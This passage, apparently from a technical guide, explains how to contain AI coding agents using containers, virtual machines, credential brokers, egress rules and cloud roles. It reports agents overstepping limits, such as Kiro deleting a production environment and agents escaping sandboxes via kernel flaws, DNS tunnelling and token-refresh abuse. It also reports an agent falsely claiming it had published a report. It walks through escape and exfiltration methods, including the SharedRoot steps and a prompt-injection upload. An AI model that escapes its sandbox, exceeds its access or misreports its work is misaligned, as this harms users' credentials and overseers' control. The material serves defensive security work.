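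A script in that container finds the image's files and the clone. If it tries to open the cloud profile, it gets a "no such file" error. The script can list and stop only the processes in its own container, which also has its own network address and `localhost`. By default, Docker removes most of root's special privileges and applies a seccomp filter that blocks some system calls.

All the containers on a machine send their system calls to the host's kernel. On macOS and Windows, Docker runs Linux containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so they share the virtual machine's kernel instead. Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, points out that a kernel bug that affects one container affects them all. The OpenAI agents that became root on a node from inside an Artifactory container used a kernel bug.

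Containers normally use the host's user IDs. Unless an administrator has turned on user ID mapping, root in a Docker container has the same ID as root on the host, and user 1000 in the container has the developer's file permissions. This doesn't affect host files that aren't mounted in the container, but it determines what a script can do in a mounted directory.

### Settings that undo the separation

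Suppose the first build in the container fails because the developer's Git settings and package cache are in her home directory. The quickest fix is to mount the whole home directory, which also brings in the cloud profile, the SSH key and the release-signing key. A script running in the container as user 1000 or as root can read all three. A read-only mount stops the script from changing the keys, but the script can still read and steal them.

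In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions but included a request to send the AWS credentials file to an outside address. Claude sent the file in 24 of 25 attempts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Because the request came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. A container without the credentials file would have prevented the theft, but one with the home directory mounted and an open network would not have.

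Some agents need to build container images or start a test database, so developers mount the container daemon's socket in the agent's container. Any script in that container then has the same power over the host as an account in the daemon's group. The limits on the agent's container don't apply to new containers, because the daemon starts them directly on the host.

Docker's privileged mode, which people often turn on to run Docker inside a container, gives the container's root user nearly all the powers of root on the host. It also gives the container access to the host's devices and removes the seccomp filter, so a script running as root in the container can mount the host's disk through its device file. In Hugging Face's cluster, the agent with the storage driver's identity got similar access by creating a pod with the node's filesystem mounted.

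Host networking gives the container the host's network connections and `localhost`, so the script can again reach databases that accept local connections without a password and, on a cloud machine, the metadata service. It doesn't expose the host's files.

None of these four settings involves a flaw in the kernel or in Docker, so a review of an agent's container should begin with the command or configuration file that starts it.

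### What an attacker has to break

An attacker needs a software flaw to escape a well-configured container. With other kinds of isolation, the flaw has to be in a different component.

| Environment | What stands between the agent's code and the host | What an attacker has to break to reach the host |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel | The host's kernel, or the software that manages the container |
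| gVisor | A second kernel that runs as a program, then the host's kernel | gVisor's kernel, then the host's kernel through a smaller set of system calls |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker, Kata) | A guest kernel, then the hypervisor and its emulated devices | The hypervisor or a device, often after becoming root in the guest |
| Confidential virtual machine | The same as for a small virtual machine | The same, but breaking the host no longer gives access to the guest's memory |

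gVisor intercepts the system calls that a container's programs make and handles them in its own kernel, which runs as an ordinary process. That process needs only a limited set of the host kernel's functions, so many flaws in the host's kernel are out of a script's reach. gVisor has flaws of its own, and Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, cite earlier findings of vulnerabilities in its network code. Each intercepted call takes longer, so a build that opens thousands of small files slows down more than a long calculation does. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service.

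A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a hypervisor uses features of the processor to keep the machine's memory separate from the host's. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that kernel therefore controls only the virtual machine. To reach the host, they need a flaw in the hypervisor or in the program that emulates the machine's disk, network card and other devices. Firecracker, one such program, emulates very few devices, which leaves less code to attack. Kata Containers runs each container in its own lightweight virtual machine.

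Ghosh puts Firecracker's start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds, which is short enough to give every job a new machine. A general-purpose virtual machine on a desktop can cause more trouble. Anthropic first ran the whole agent for Claude Cowork, its desktop product for office work, inside such a machine, and any start-up failure made the product unusable. It later moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Corporate customers also found that the machine's isolation prevented their security monitoring software from inspecting what happened inside it.

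In a confidential virtual machine, the processor and its firmware prevent the host from reading or changing the guest's memory. Arm, AMD and Intel each have a version. These machines were designed for customers who don't trust the host, so they do little by themselves to contain an agent. A hostile script inside one can still attack roughly the same hypervisor and devices as in an ordinary virtual machine. The protection is useful when something other than the agent, such as the program that checks its requests, has to survive an attack on the host.

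The order in the table assumes that each environment shares only what the agent needs. A virtual machine that mounts the developer's home directory exposes more than a plain container that mounts only the clone.

### The Claude Cowork escape

In July 2026, researchers at the company Accomplish AI reported that an agent in a local Claude Cowork session could get out of its Linux virtual machine and read and write files across the user's Mac. They called the finding SharedRoot and gave the details to a news site before publication. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026), it worked as follows:

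1. Cowork gave each session a disposable user account in the virtual machine, without special privileges and with a seccomp filter.
2. That account could create its own user and network namespaces, which gave it administrator powers over a private network inside the machine.
3. Those powers let it reach a part of the Linux kernel that edits network packets. A recently disclosed flaw there, CVE-2026-46331, let the agent become root in the virtual machine.
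4. Root in the machine had read and write access to the Mac's entire filesystem, which Cowork had mounted where only root could see it. The agent could then open whatever the logged-in Mac user could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials.

The kernel flaw took the agent only as far as step 3, where it became root in a disposable virtual machine. The agent did not break through Apple's hypervisor, which separates that machine from the Mac. It reached the Mac through a channel that Cowork had opened. The next table shows which of the Mac's files the agent could reach in each combination.

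| | Cowork shares only the connected folders | Cowork shares the whole disk with the machine's root |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stays an ordinary user | Connected folders | Connected folders |
| The agent becomes root | Connected folders | Everything the Mac user can open |

Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI argued that patching this flaw would not be enough, because similar flaws regularly appear in the same part of the kernel. The researchers recommended blocking access to the vulnerable code, for instance by disabling unprivileged user namespaces. They also recommended sharing only the connected folders with the virtual machine, or at minimum mounting the disk read-only. A read-only mount would prevent the agent from planting files on the Mac, but root in the virtual machine could still read every key there, so sharing only the connected folders is much better.

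The researchers' account is hard to reconcile with a description of the design that Anthropic published earlier, which said that the virtual machine mounts the user's workspace and `.claude` folder and that nothing else on the host is visible. That description may apply to what the ordinary session account sees, or to an earlier version. Anthropic also listed six isolation mechanisms, of which only two operate outside the guest's kernel and would still work if an agent became root. It had kept the other four minimal because it expected the outer two to provide most of the protection. If the researchers are right, the limit on which folders the agent could open was among the four that depended on the guest's kernel.

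The Hacker News reports that Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without issuing a fix, but the same article says that about 500,000 users were affected before a patch. Later versions run sessions in the cloud by default. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* also describes people who chose local sessions as still exposed. Both articles rely on the researchers for the technical details. SOCRadar, a threat-intelligence company, found no confirmed use of the technique by attackers.

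By October 2026, local sessions remained only for existing desktop installations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, which does not mention SharedRoot. On individual plans, they cover only tasks that a user started on the device before 6 October. In a cloud session, the agent's code runs on Anthropic's servers, and when it needs a file from the Mac, the desktop app checks that the file is in a connected folder. That check is an application-level control, but a script on Anthropic's servers can't bypass it by opening the file directly, because the script doesn't run under the Mac user's account. But cloud sessions also require the user's files to leave the Mac for processing.

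Unlike SharedRoot, two other Cowork flaws from the same period require the attacker to already be running code on the user's computer. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) describes a way to run commands as root inside the sandbox on Windows. Anthropic rejected that report because of this requirement, a reason that would not apply to SharedRoot. Rapid7 (2026) lists a flaw that let code running as the Mac user alter the virtual machine's disk image, which Cowork then trusted at the next start.

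### Tracekit Box

Tracekit Box is an open-source system that gives each agent job its own Firecracker virtual machine and controls what leaves it. The machine has no network card and exchanges data with the host only through vsock, a direct channel between the two. A daemon on the host handles everything that arrives over vsock. Before the daemon starts a command or opens a connection, it submits the action to the signer, a separate program that nothing inside the machine can contact. The signer allows or refuses the action and signs a record of the decision.

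For the developer's failing test, a job would go like this:

1. The daemon copies the project to a read-only disk, leaving out the `.git` directory and files that usually hold credentials, such as `.env`. It adds an empty writable layer on top.
2. The agent edits the code and runs the tests. If it installs a package, its request goes to a proxy on the host.
3. The proxy looks up the server's address itself. It refuses private addresses and the cloud metadata address even if the list of permitted hosts includes them, and it connects only to the address it has checked.
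4. If the server is not on the list, the connection waits for up to two minutes while the signer and then a person on the host decide whether to allow it.
5. When the job ends, the daemon turns the contents of the writable layer into a patch. The signer decides on each file before the daemon writes anything to the developer's copy of the project.

The host does every lookup in DNS, the system that translates names into addresses, so the virtual machine makes none. This closes a route that an agent has already used elsewhere. According to Ghosh, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that an agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot by tunnelling through DNS, which the sandbox's network filter did not cover.

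The file-by-file patch also helps with the write-back problem because the developer can require explicit approval of changes to sensitive files. A malicious line in a test can still get through if nobody spots it.

Ghosh treats everything inside the virtual machine as hostile, including its kernel, and trusts the host, the signer and the person who approves connections. The signer currently runs on the same host as the daemon. If it also runs under the developer's account, the agent in the virtual machine can't reach its key, but the developer's other programs could. Ghosh considers this arrangement suitable only for development and recommends a separate user for the signer and a witness on another host. Version 0 also doesn't use Firecracker's jailer, which confines the Firecracker process on the host, so an attacker who escaped the virtual machine would face one fewer barrier.

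The signed record covers what crosses the boundary, but not each program the agent starts inside the machine. The daemon doesn't evaluate what the agent sends to a permitted server. Some permitted servers, such as package proxies, also fetch content for their callers, so they can pass data on to third parties.

All 13 end-to-end checks passed on a machine with hardware virtualization, including checks that there was no network interface and that requests to the metadata address were refused. The test took 28.5 seconds, including the image download and start-up. Ghosh also sent automatically generated malformed input to 15 parts of the software and found nine faults, all since fixed. These results suggest that the controls work in the cases tested and that Ghosh has looked for bugs in the code a hostile guest would attack first, but they don't measure how hard it would be for a capable attacker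 to escape. At about 25,600 lines, Tracekit Box is small enough to audit, but its guarantees also depend on Firecracker, the signer and the host's kernel.

### Airlock

An attacker who escapes from a Tracekit Box machine and takes over the host gets the secrets stored there and can reach the signer. Airlock, from Imperial College London and Microsoft Azure Research, is designed to keep the controls working even after the host is taken over. It runs the agent and its tools in one confidential virtual machine and the supervisor, which holds the credentials and checks the agent's requests, in another. The host can't read the private memory of either machine, and the machines can't read each other's.

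The agent's machine can reach the outside only through a filesystem device and a socket device, and the supervisor's machine operates both. When the agent requests a connection to a code host, the supervisor checks the request against the user's policy, adds a credential if the policy allows, opens the connection and logs it. An agent that gains root on its machine can send malformed requests, but it has no other network card or disk to use.

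Normally, requests between two virtual machines pass through the host. Abdollahi and colleagues changed the Arm firmware that manages confidential virtual machines so that two of them can notify each other directly and share memory that the host cannot read. The host still allocates memory and processor time, so it can delay or stop both machines. A user can check that a machine started with the right supervisor by using attestation, in which the firmware reports a hash of the machine's initial contents. Attestation can't show whether the supervisor has been compromised since then.

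The design assumes that the processor, the firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine work correctly. That machine contains a complete kernel, the supervisor, the policy software and the code behind both devices, all of which must handle input from a hostile agent. Although the agent can attack it only through a narrow interface, the trusted part is far larger than Anderson's third requirement would allow. An attacker who breaks in gets the credentials and control of the policy, and only log entries that the supervisor has already anchored in an outside append-only ledger remain trustworthy.

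Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, denial of service and the misuse of services that the policy permits. They also acknowledge that an agent and a compromised host could still pass each other information, for example through the timing of device accesses. Airlock protects only the credentials in the supervisor's machine. If the developer ran Airlock on her laptop and the agent escaped to the host, her cloud profile would still be in her home directory on the host.

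The prototype can run existing agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The researchers checked its functions in an emulator and measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a small development board, to approximate the overhead on hardware with Arm's confidential-computing feature. Sending a signal from one machine to the other and back took a median of 9.9 microseconds, compared with 38.5 for an existing method that goes through the host. Sockets between the machines carried 51 to 70 per cent less data per second than a local socket within a single virtual machine.

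According to the paper's abstract, filesystem performance fell by less than 15 per cent, although small buffered writes had higher latency. The abstract also lists an increase in latency of under 15 per cent for short network messages, but according to the introduction, that latency improved. The two statements may use different baselines.

Abdollahi and colleagues expect the lower bandwidth to have a limited effect on typical agent tasks. This is plausible for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model, but less so for one that downloads large datasets. Measurements on a development board aren't enough to determine the design's overhead on a server. Most servers and many laptops have AMD or Intel processors, and the researchers say a version for those would need the two companies' cooperation.

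### Secrets inside the isolated environment

Suppose the developer runs the agent in a confidential virtual machine and copies her `.env` file into it because the tests need the database password. A script run by the agent opens the file with an ordinary system call, and the guest's kernel allows it, so the attacker doesn't have to break the hypervisor or the processor. The hardware prevents the host from reading the password in the machine's memory, but it doesn't protect the password from the agent, which runs inside the machine.

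Blocking unknown servers doesn't always stop an agent from leaking files it can read. Anthropic describes a Cowork case in which a malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to the attacker's Anthropic account. The upload went to `api.anthropic.com`, which Cowork has to permit in order to work. The virtual machine's isolation held throughout. Anthropic has since added a proxy that rejects requests to that address unless they carry the session's own token.

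Giving the agent a password to a throwaway database limits the damage, but the SSH key it needs to push its fix has no harmless substitute, because a harmless key couldn't push. That key and the program that uses it for the agent have to stay outside the machine.

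## Keeping credentials with a broker outside the sandbox

A credential broker is a program that holds a secret and uses it to perform approved requests for the agent. It returns the result without revealing the secret. Similarly, in OpenSSH's login server, an unprivileged process sends requests to a privileged monitor, which uses the machine's private key on its behalf.

Giving the agent its own copy of a key is simpler than using a broker, but if the key leaks, somebody may use it before the developer replaces it. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment in which two researchers at Stony Brook University published 300 container images containing decoy keys. In the first round of 100 images, bots used half of the AWS keys within 51 seconds and all of them within 15 minutes. A key that leaks somewhere less public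 may go unused for longer, but the developer can't count on that.

### One brokered request

Suppose the agent has fixed the failing test in its virtual machine and wants to push the commit. A broker on the host holds the SSH key. The push works as follows:

1. The agent sends the broker a message that names a service (the code host), an action (push), a commit and a branch. The message contains no key.
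2. The broker identifies the caller from the channel on which the message arrived.
3. It looks up the rules for that caller and checks the destination, the action and the arguments. The rules might allow pushes to one repository, only to branches whose names start with `agent/`, and never a deletion.
4. It copies the commit into its own repository, confirms that the server is the real code host, and pushes with the SSH key.
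5. It removes any secrets from the server's reply, returns the rest to the agent and logs the request where the agent can't edit it.

The broker ignores any information about the sender in the message itself, because a script can identify itself as the developer. On a Unix socket, the broker can get the user ID of the process at the other end from the kernel. For virtual machines, the host can give each machine its own channel, so the channel identifies the machine.

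Neither method distinguishes between programs in the same virtual machine or under the same account. A hostile package that the agent installed can send the same requests as the agent, so the rules have to be safe for any code that runs there.

The broker needs its own repository because a Git hook planted in the agent's clone would run under the broker's identity and could read the key.

### Running the broker under another identity

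If the broker runs under the agent's user ID, a script can read the broker's key file, edit its rules or start a second copy with different rules. Marking the broker as non-dumpable would protect its memory but not its files. The broker therefore needs to run under its own account or outside the agent's virtual machine. If the agent shares an account with the developer, a broker under a separate account can keep the key safe but can't distinguish the agent's requests from the developer's.

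After an incident, Daytona (2026), which provides sandboxes for running code, told customers in April to replace API keys they had used with sandboxes that allowed `sudo`. Sandboxes without `sudo` or root were not exploitable, which suggests that only the boundary between root and ordinary accounts protected the keys.

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in small virtual machines and keeps most keys with a proxy on the host. However, Arrange Act Assert, a developer's blog, points out that credentials for image registries go into a file inside the virtual machine so that the agent can download and upload images. The agent can read that file.

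The same product lets programs in the virtual machine use the developer's `ssh-agent`. Network rules limit which servers a script there can contact, but `ssh-agent` doesn't check which repository or command a login is for.

### CapSeal

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that performs the whole remote action instead of only signing. The agent's tools contact the broker over a Unix socket, and the broker verifies the caller's identity through the kernel. The agent then requests a capability by naming a secret, a purpose and limits, such as one method, host and path. A policy grants the request, refuses it or requires further approval.

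If the policy allows the request, the agent receives a handle that works only in that session, for a limited time and number of calls. Each call carries a sequence number, a random value and a timestamp, so the broker can reject a copy of an earlier call.

The agent proposes the limits, so the protection depends on the policy that approves them. If the policy approves any limits the agent requests, the agent can choose its own destinations. The agent must also be unable to edit the policy.

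| | HTTP requests | SSH commands |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Method, host and path | Host, user and the server's public key |
| Arguments | Size, headers and the structure of the body | Start of the command and number of arguments |
| Use of the secret | The broker adds it and rejects authorization headers from the agent | The broker logs in and runs the command, with no forwarding |
| Reply | The broker removes credentials | The broker limits the size |

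Checking the server's public key prevents an impostor from receiving the command, but in the paper's sample SSH request, the field for that key contains only the name of a key type. If the broker checked only the type, any server with a key of that type would pass, so a deployment needs to specify the key itself.

Jin and colleagues assume that the operating system separates processes and correctly reports who is at the other end of a socket. They also trust the broker, its policy engine, its secret store and its log, and exclude attackers who have root or control the kernel. An agent with passwordless `sudo` on the broker's host would break these assumptions.

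In tests comparing CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent its credentials directly, both of the other systems revealed an API key every time they were prompted to, and CapSeal never did. None of the three revealed an SSH key. The tests used scripted drivers instead of a real model, so they don't show how often a real model would comply with such a prompt.

The tests provide less evidence about misuse. Jin and colleagues saw no successful request outside the permitted scope under CapSeal or either of the other two systems, so the result doesn't show that CapSeal's destination and command checks prevented anything. All three systems completed every legitimate task. In tests against local servers, brokering added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical HTTP request and 0.2 to an SSH command, so speed is unlikely to be a reason to avoid it.

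### Corvic's test of its own vault

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial broker, Corvic Security Vault. They work for Corvic and ran the tests on its platform. The agent's code names a connector, a stored configuration for one outside service, and the vault adds the credential only to requests to that service's address.

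On 27 September 2026, they ran two experiments inside the platform's Python sandbox, one with a connector for GitHub and one for FRED, an economic data service. All 16 security checks passed:

| What they checked | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| The vault adds the credential only for the configured host | 5 of 5 |
| No credential in environment variables | 2 of 2 |
| No credential in the tested file locations | 2 of 2 |
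| No credential sent to unrelated services | 2 of 2 |
| The calling code cannot see the credential | 2 of 2 |
| No access to cloud metadata services | 2 of 2 |
| An authorized request works | 1 of 1 |

The authorized request retrieved an account's details from GitHub, although the calling code supplied no credential. The researchers also called echo services, which return whatever they receive, and found no credential in the replies. A request to OpenAI's API failed for lack of authentication while the GitHub connector was attached.

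The FRED connector failed because the vault was set to put the key in a header, but FRED expects it in the URL. The failure exposed no key, but no authenticated FRED request succeeded, so only the GitHub experiment showed the vault supplying a credential to one service and withholding it from others.

Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects or attacks that change the address behind a hostname, nor did they test whether an agent could capture a newly refreshed login token. They present the study as a functional check, not a certification. They rated eight threats by their own judgement, on a scale up to 25. With the vault, their rating for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but their rating for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15.

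### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

In Docker Sandboxes, the agent sends requests with a placeholder instead of a key, and a proxy on the host substitutes the real key. A kit, a packaged agent configuration that may come from a third party, lists the destinations that should receive the real key. The developer approves the kit's request for a credential. Since version 0.43.0, released on 15 September 2026, Docker Sandboxes has recorded the service and the destinations the developer approved.

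Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found that the proxy never checked the recorded destinations. According to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026), the proxy checked only whether the developer had approved the service, then sent the key wherever the current version of the kit specified. A kit's publisher could therefore get the developer's approval for `api.anthropic.com`, then release an update that sent her key to another server without showing her a new prompt.

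Kennedy demonstrated this with a dummy key and a test server on his own machine. The approval stayed valid after he deleted the sandbox. Thirteen built-in integrations shared the affected code, including those for OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, but he tested only Anthropic's. The Hacker News knew of no attacks that used the flaw.

The virtual machine worked as intended throughout. The proxy failed because the kit itself supplied the list of destinations that was supposed to restrict its use of the key. Network rules didn't provide a second barrier, because a new version of the kit could add its own server to the sandbox's permitted destinations without a prompt.

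Docker fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-136998, in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. The proxy now enforces the approved destinations, with separate approvals for API keys and OAuth logins. It treats an approval with no recorded destinations as missing, according to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*.

PCQuest advises users to upgrade, replace any keys that may have leaked, and check their API bills and repository activity. The policy log is little help in deciding which keys to replace, because it recorded that each connection was allowed but not that the proxy had added a key. All sandboxes on a computer also shared stored secrets by default, so a kit approved for one project could expose the key the others used.

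### Permitted actions and tokens in replies

Even if the broker keeps the key, an agent can also do harm through a permitted action. Suppose the rules let it push to any branch whose name starts with `agent/`. If the company's build system automatically tests new branches, it will run the agent's code under the build system's identity and possibly with its credentials. The developer therefore needs to know what each permitted action triggers elsewhere. She could require her approval for each push, or withhold secrets from builds of those branches.

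Replies can leak secrets too. Some services include the caller's request in an error message, and if the broker passes that message on unchanged, the agent receives the key. A broker can search each reply for the secrets it holds, but it may miss an encoded copy.

Login and token-refresh requests are a further problem because the reply contains a new token that the broker has never seen. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) explains that OpenAI's agents used such a request to gain administrator rights over the package proxy in the Hugging Face incident. The proxy didn't verify the signature on the old token, so an agent with a read-only token could claim to be an administrator and receive a new token with those rights. The broker should refresh tokens itself, store the new ones and refuse login and refresh requests from the agent.

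### Egress rules

A broker controls only the requests that go through it, so without further restrictions, a script could send the project's source code directly to an untrusted server. Egress rules limit where the agent's environment can send network traffic, usually by blocking all hosts except those on an approved list.

The rules have to cover every protocol that can carry data. Docker describes rules that check web traffic, other TCP connections and DNS lookups, and block ICMP, the protocol that `ping` uses. UDP is off by default. Earlier versions had gaps:

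- The DNS server forwarded lookups for any name, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026). A script could put data in the name it looked up, and the server responsible for that name would receive it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) lists versions from 0.13.0 up to, but not including, 0.33.0 as affected.
- The ICMP block applied when a network was first created but not after the Docker daemon restarted, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026).

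An administrator should therefore test each protocol separately, and again after a restart.

#### The network access of a permitted server

A permitted host has its own network connections and credentials. If code in the sandbox takes control of the host, it can use them too, as OpenAI's agents used the package proxy's internet connection. GitLab observes that people usually judge a permitted host by what data could leave through it and overlook what an attacker could reach from it.

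GitLab recommends treating any internal service that untrusted code can contact as though it faced the internet. For a package proxy, it also suggests three specific measures:

- Block the administration and token-refresh functions, since a program that downloads packages never needs them.
- Limit the proxy's own outgoing connections to the registries it serves.
- Watch for unusual traffic, such as long connections, large uploads or many requests for packages that don't exist.

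These measures would make a flaw in the proxy much less useful to an agent. They can't make a public code host safe in the same way, because the developer doesn't control what that host can reach.

#### What a permitted request contains

Docker's network filter, like Claude Code's proxy by default, checks a request's domain but not its content. The filter's default list includes broad entries such as `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services besides AI.

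In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) measured the effect of this gap in November 2026. A coding agent worked on small repository tasks, some of which required uploading something, such as a status report, to an approved service. In the attack versions, the project contained text meant to make the agent do harm, for instance by adding a secret from the environment file to an upload. The agent was allowed to read that file. A guard checked the agent's tool calls, and a sandbox blocked the network and protected certain files. In some configurations, a mediator on the host sent requests that the guard had approved.

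Singh and Srinivasa judged each run by what the services received and which files changed. They counted a run as harmful if the secret reached a service, the agent contacted an unapproved service, or a protected file changed. The table combines their 110-run pilot and a separate 300-run set of tasks, with two runs of each task per configuration.

| Configuration | Harmful attack runs, pilot | Ordinary runs completed, pilot | Harmful attack runs, larger set | Ordinary runs completed, larger set |
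|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a content check | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox prevented all observed harm, but it also blocked every legitimate upload. The mediator restored those uploads, but it also delivered secrets to the approved service because the guard's rule covered only the destination, not the content.

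The content check rejected any request that contained a complete line from a sensitive file. In the larger set, it failed when the agent sent the secret's value without the variable name. In a separate 72-run study, it also missed secrets that the agent encoded. A stricter rule in that study blocked web requests and shell commands after the agent read a sensitive file. This prevented the leaks but also stopped the agent from encoding a public file and sending its report.

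Singh and Srinivasa repeated the comparison with SafeAgents, which combines a scanner with a model that judges suspicious calls, and OpenShell, which restricts the running program. With a mediator added, one attack delivered the whole environment file in encoded form on both attempts. The scanner found nothing suspicious in those requests, so the judge never saw them. In the study's 80 runs, 18 calls reached the judge, and 12 of those ended in errors that blocked the action. A later replay suggests the judge had run out of output tokens.

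The mediator was then allowed to send only a few exact messages. This stopped both attack uploads, but it also stopped both legitimate ones because the agent had written a line break as a backslash and the letter n. After each refusal, the agent claimed it had published the report. In four runs, a revised rule that accepted different ways of writing the same message allowed both legitimate uploads and stopped both attacks.

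The study used one model, and the researchers wrote the tasks and built the mediator themselves, so its rates don't apply to other systems. But one case is enough to show that approving a destination doesn't make the content sent there safe. The final rule worked because the researchers knew in advance what the public message should contain.

The developer can't list every acceptable commit in advance, but she can keep valuable keys off the agent's machine, so that a commit can't contain them, and read each commit before the broker pushes it. The agent still needs the project's source code, and could send that code to any permitted service that accepts uploads.

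## Cloud roles, permission limits and separate accounts

A broker can hold a cloud credential as well as an SSH key, but this is awkward when the agent's code makes many different calls to the cloud provider. For example, a test suite that reads hundreds of files from a storage bucket is usually written to load a credential through the provider's own library. The company can instead give the agent its own IAM role. Like a broker's rules, the role's permissions must be safe for any code the agent runs.

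It is easier to let the agent use a role that an engineer already has, and an outage at Amazon shows the risk.

### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, AWS's Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, failed in one region for 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing Amazon employees, attributed the failure to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. According to Gizmodo's summary of that report, Kiro was working autonomously when it hit a problem and chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Two people normally had to approve Kiro's changes, but it was working with an engineer who had broader permissions.

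Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. In its statement, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted the environment. Employees told the newspaper that this was at least the second recent disruption involving the company's AI tools, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon first replied that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, according to The Decoder. Amazon later called the claim that a second event affected AWS entirely false. Both replies could be true if the second incident affected a system outside AWS.

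For access control, it matters little whether the engineer or the agent was to blame. Both versions of events describe the role as too broad. If Kiro did delete the environment, a role without permission to delete it would have prevented that, whoever made the request. Neither version lists the role's permissions, so outsiders can't tell which ones it should not have had.

Amazon has since required peer review for production access. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

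### How AWS decides whether to allow a request

Several kinds of policy can apply to one request:

- The identity policy lists what a role may do.
- The permissions boundary sets the most that the role may do, whatever its identity policy allows.
- A session policy narrows one period of use. Whoever starts the session can supply it.
- Service control policies cover the identities in an account, and resource control policies cover its resources. A company sets both centrally for its whole organisation.

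AWS (2025) describes how it combines them. It first looks for an explicit deny in any policy that applies, and a single one is enough to refuse the request. It then checks that each kind of policy in force allows the action. In the common case, where the resource has no policy of its own, the permitted actions are:

*identity policy ∩ permissions boundary ∩ session policy ∩ organisation-wide policies, minus every explicit deny*

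The symbol ∩ means an action has to be in both sets. If a role has no boundary or no session policy, that term drops out. But a role with no identity policy can do nothing in this case, because AWS denies any action that no policy allows.

A boundary therefore doesn't grant any permissions. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user named Shirley, whose identity policy allows only `iam:CreateUser`. Her boundary doesn't allow that action, so she can't do anything.

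Suppose the company's overnight agent only has to read test data from a bucket. Its role has an identity policy that somebody copied from another project, and that policy allows too much. The other policies limit it as follows:

| Action | Identity policy | Boundary | Session policy | Organisation-wide policies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `s3:GetObject` (read a file) | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allow | Allowed |
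| `s3:PutObject` (write a file) | Allows | Allows | No mention | Allow | Refused |
| `secretsmanager:GetSecretValue` (read a secret) | Allows | No mention | No mention | Allow | Refused |
| `s3:DeleteObject` (delete a file) | Allows | Allows | Allows | Deny | Refused |

#### When the resource has its own policy

A bucket or other resource can have a policy that names who may use it. Within one account, AWS adds the permissions in that policy to those in the identity policy, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*. Either policy is therefore usually enough to grant access, unless another policy limits that access.

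The other limits on that access depend on whom the resource's policy names. If the bucket's policy allows the agent's role to use `s3:PutObject`, AWS still refuses the write in the table because the session policy doesn't mention it. But if the bucket's policy names the agent's role session, which is one particular use of the role, AWS allows the write even if none of the identity policy, boundary and session policy mentions it. Boundaries and session policies also don't limit a grant that has a wildcard as its principal and specifies the role in a condition.

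An administrator who reads only the role's policies would miss these grants. Limits that must always hold should be explicit denies, which override every allow. In the example, an explicit deny would stop the agent from deleting a file even if the bucket's policy allowed its session to do so.

Google Cloud grants permissions through allow policies on an organisation, folder, project or resource, and can restrict them with deny policies and principal access boundary policies. Azure combines the role assignments made at each level from the management group down to the resource, and a deny assignment overrides them.

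### One role for each task

If the agent that fixes tests shares a role with an agent that updates the company's servers, each has the permissions of both. A hostile package in the test project could then change the servers. If each task has its own role, the administrator can write that role's policy from a short list of what the task does.

A launcher, a small service outside the agent's environment, can start each job. It assumes the task's role, attaches a session policy that limits access to the one bucket folder the job needs, and gives the agent the temporary keys. On AWS, the launcher can set these keys to expire after as little as 15 minutes. It can also put the job's number in the session name, so that anyone reading the cloud account's log can distinguish the job's calls from those of other jobs and the developer.

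The agent must not have the launcher's own credential, because a script could use it to start a new session without the session policy or under another task's role.

A script can still do a lot in 15 minutes. If the company detects a theft within that time, an administrator can add an explicit deny for all of the role's sessions that began before a given time.

### Workload identity in Kubernetes

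In a Kubernetes cluster, the equivalent is a separate service account and workload role for each task. The separation depends on several settings:

1. The role's trust policy, which lists who may assume it, has to name the exact cluster, namespace (a named section of the cluster) and service account. A wildcard in place of the service account's name lets other pods in the namespace take on the role.
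2. The cluster has to block pods from the metadata service, and so from the node's role.
3. The agent must not be able to create pods in a namespace that contains stronger service accounts. Whoever creates a pod chooses its service account, so this permission amounts to permission to use every service account there.
4. Agent jobs should run on nodes that they don't share with more privileged pods, because root on a node can read every pod's token.

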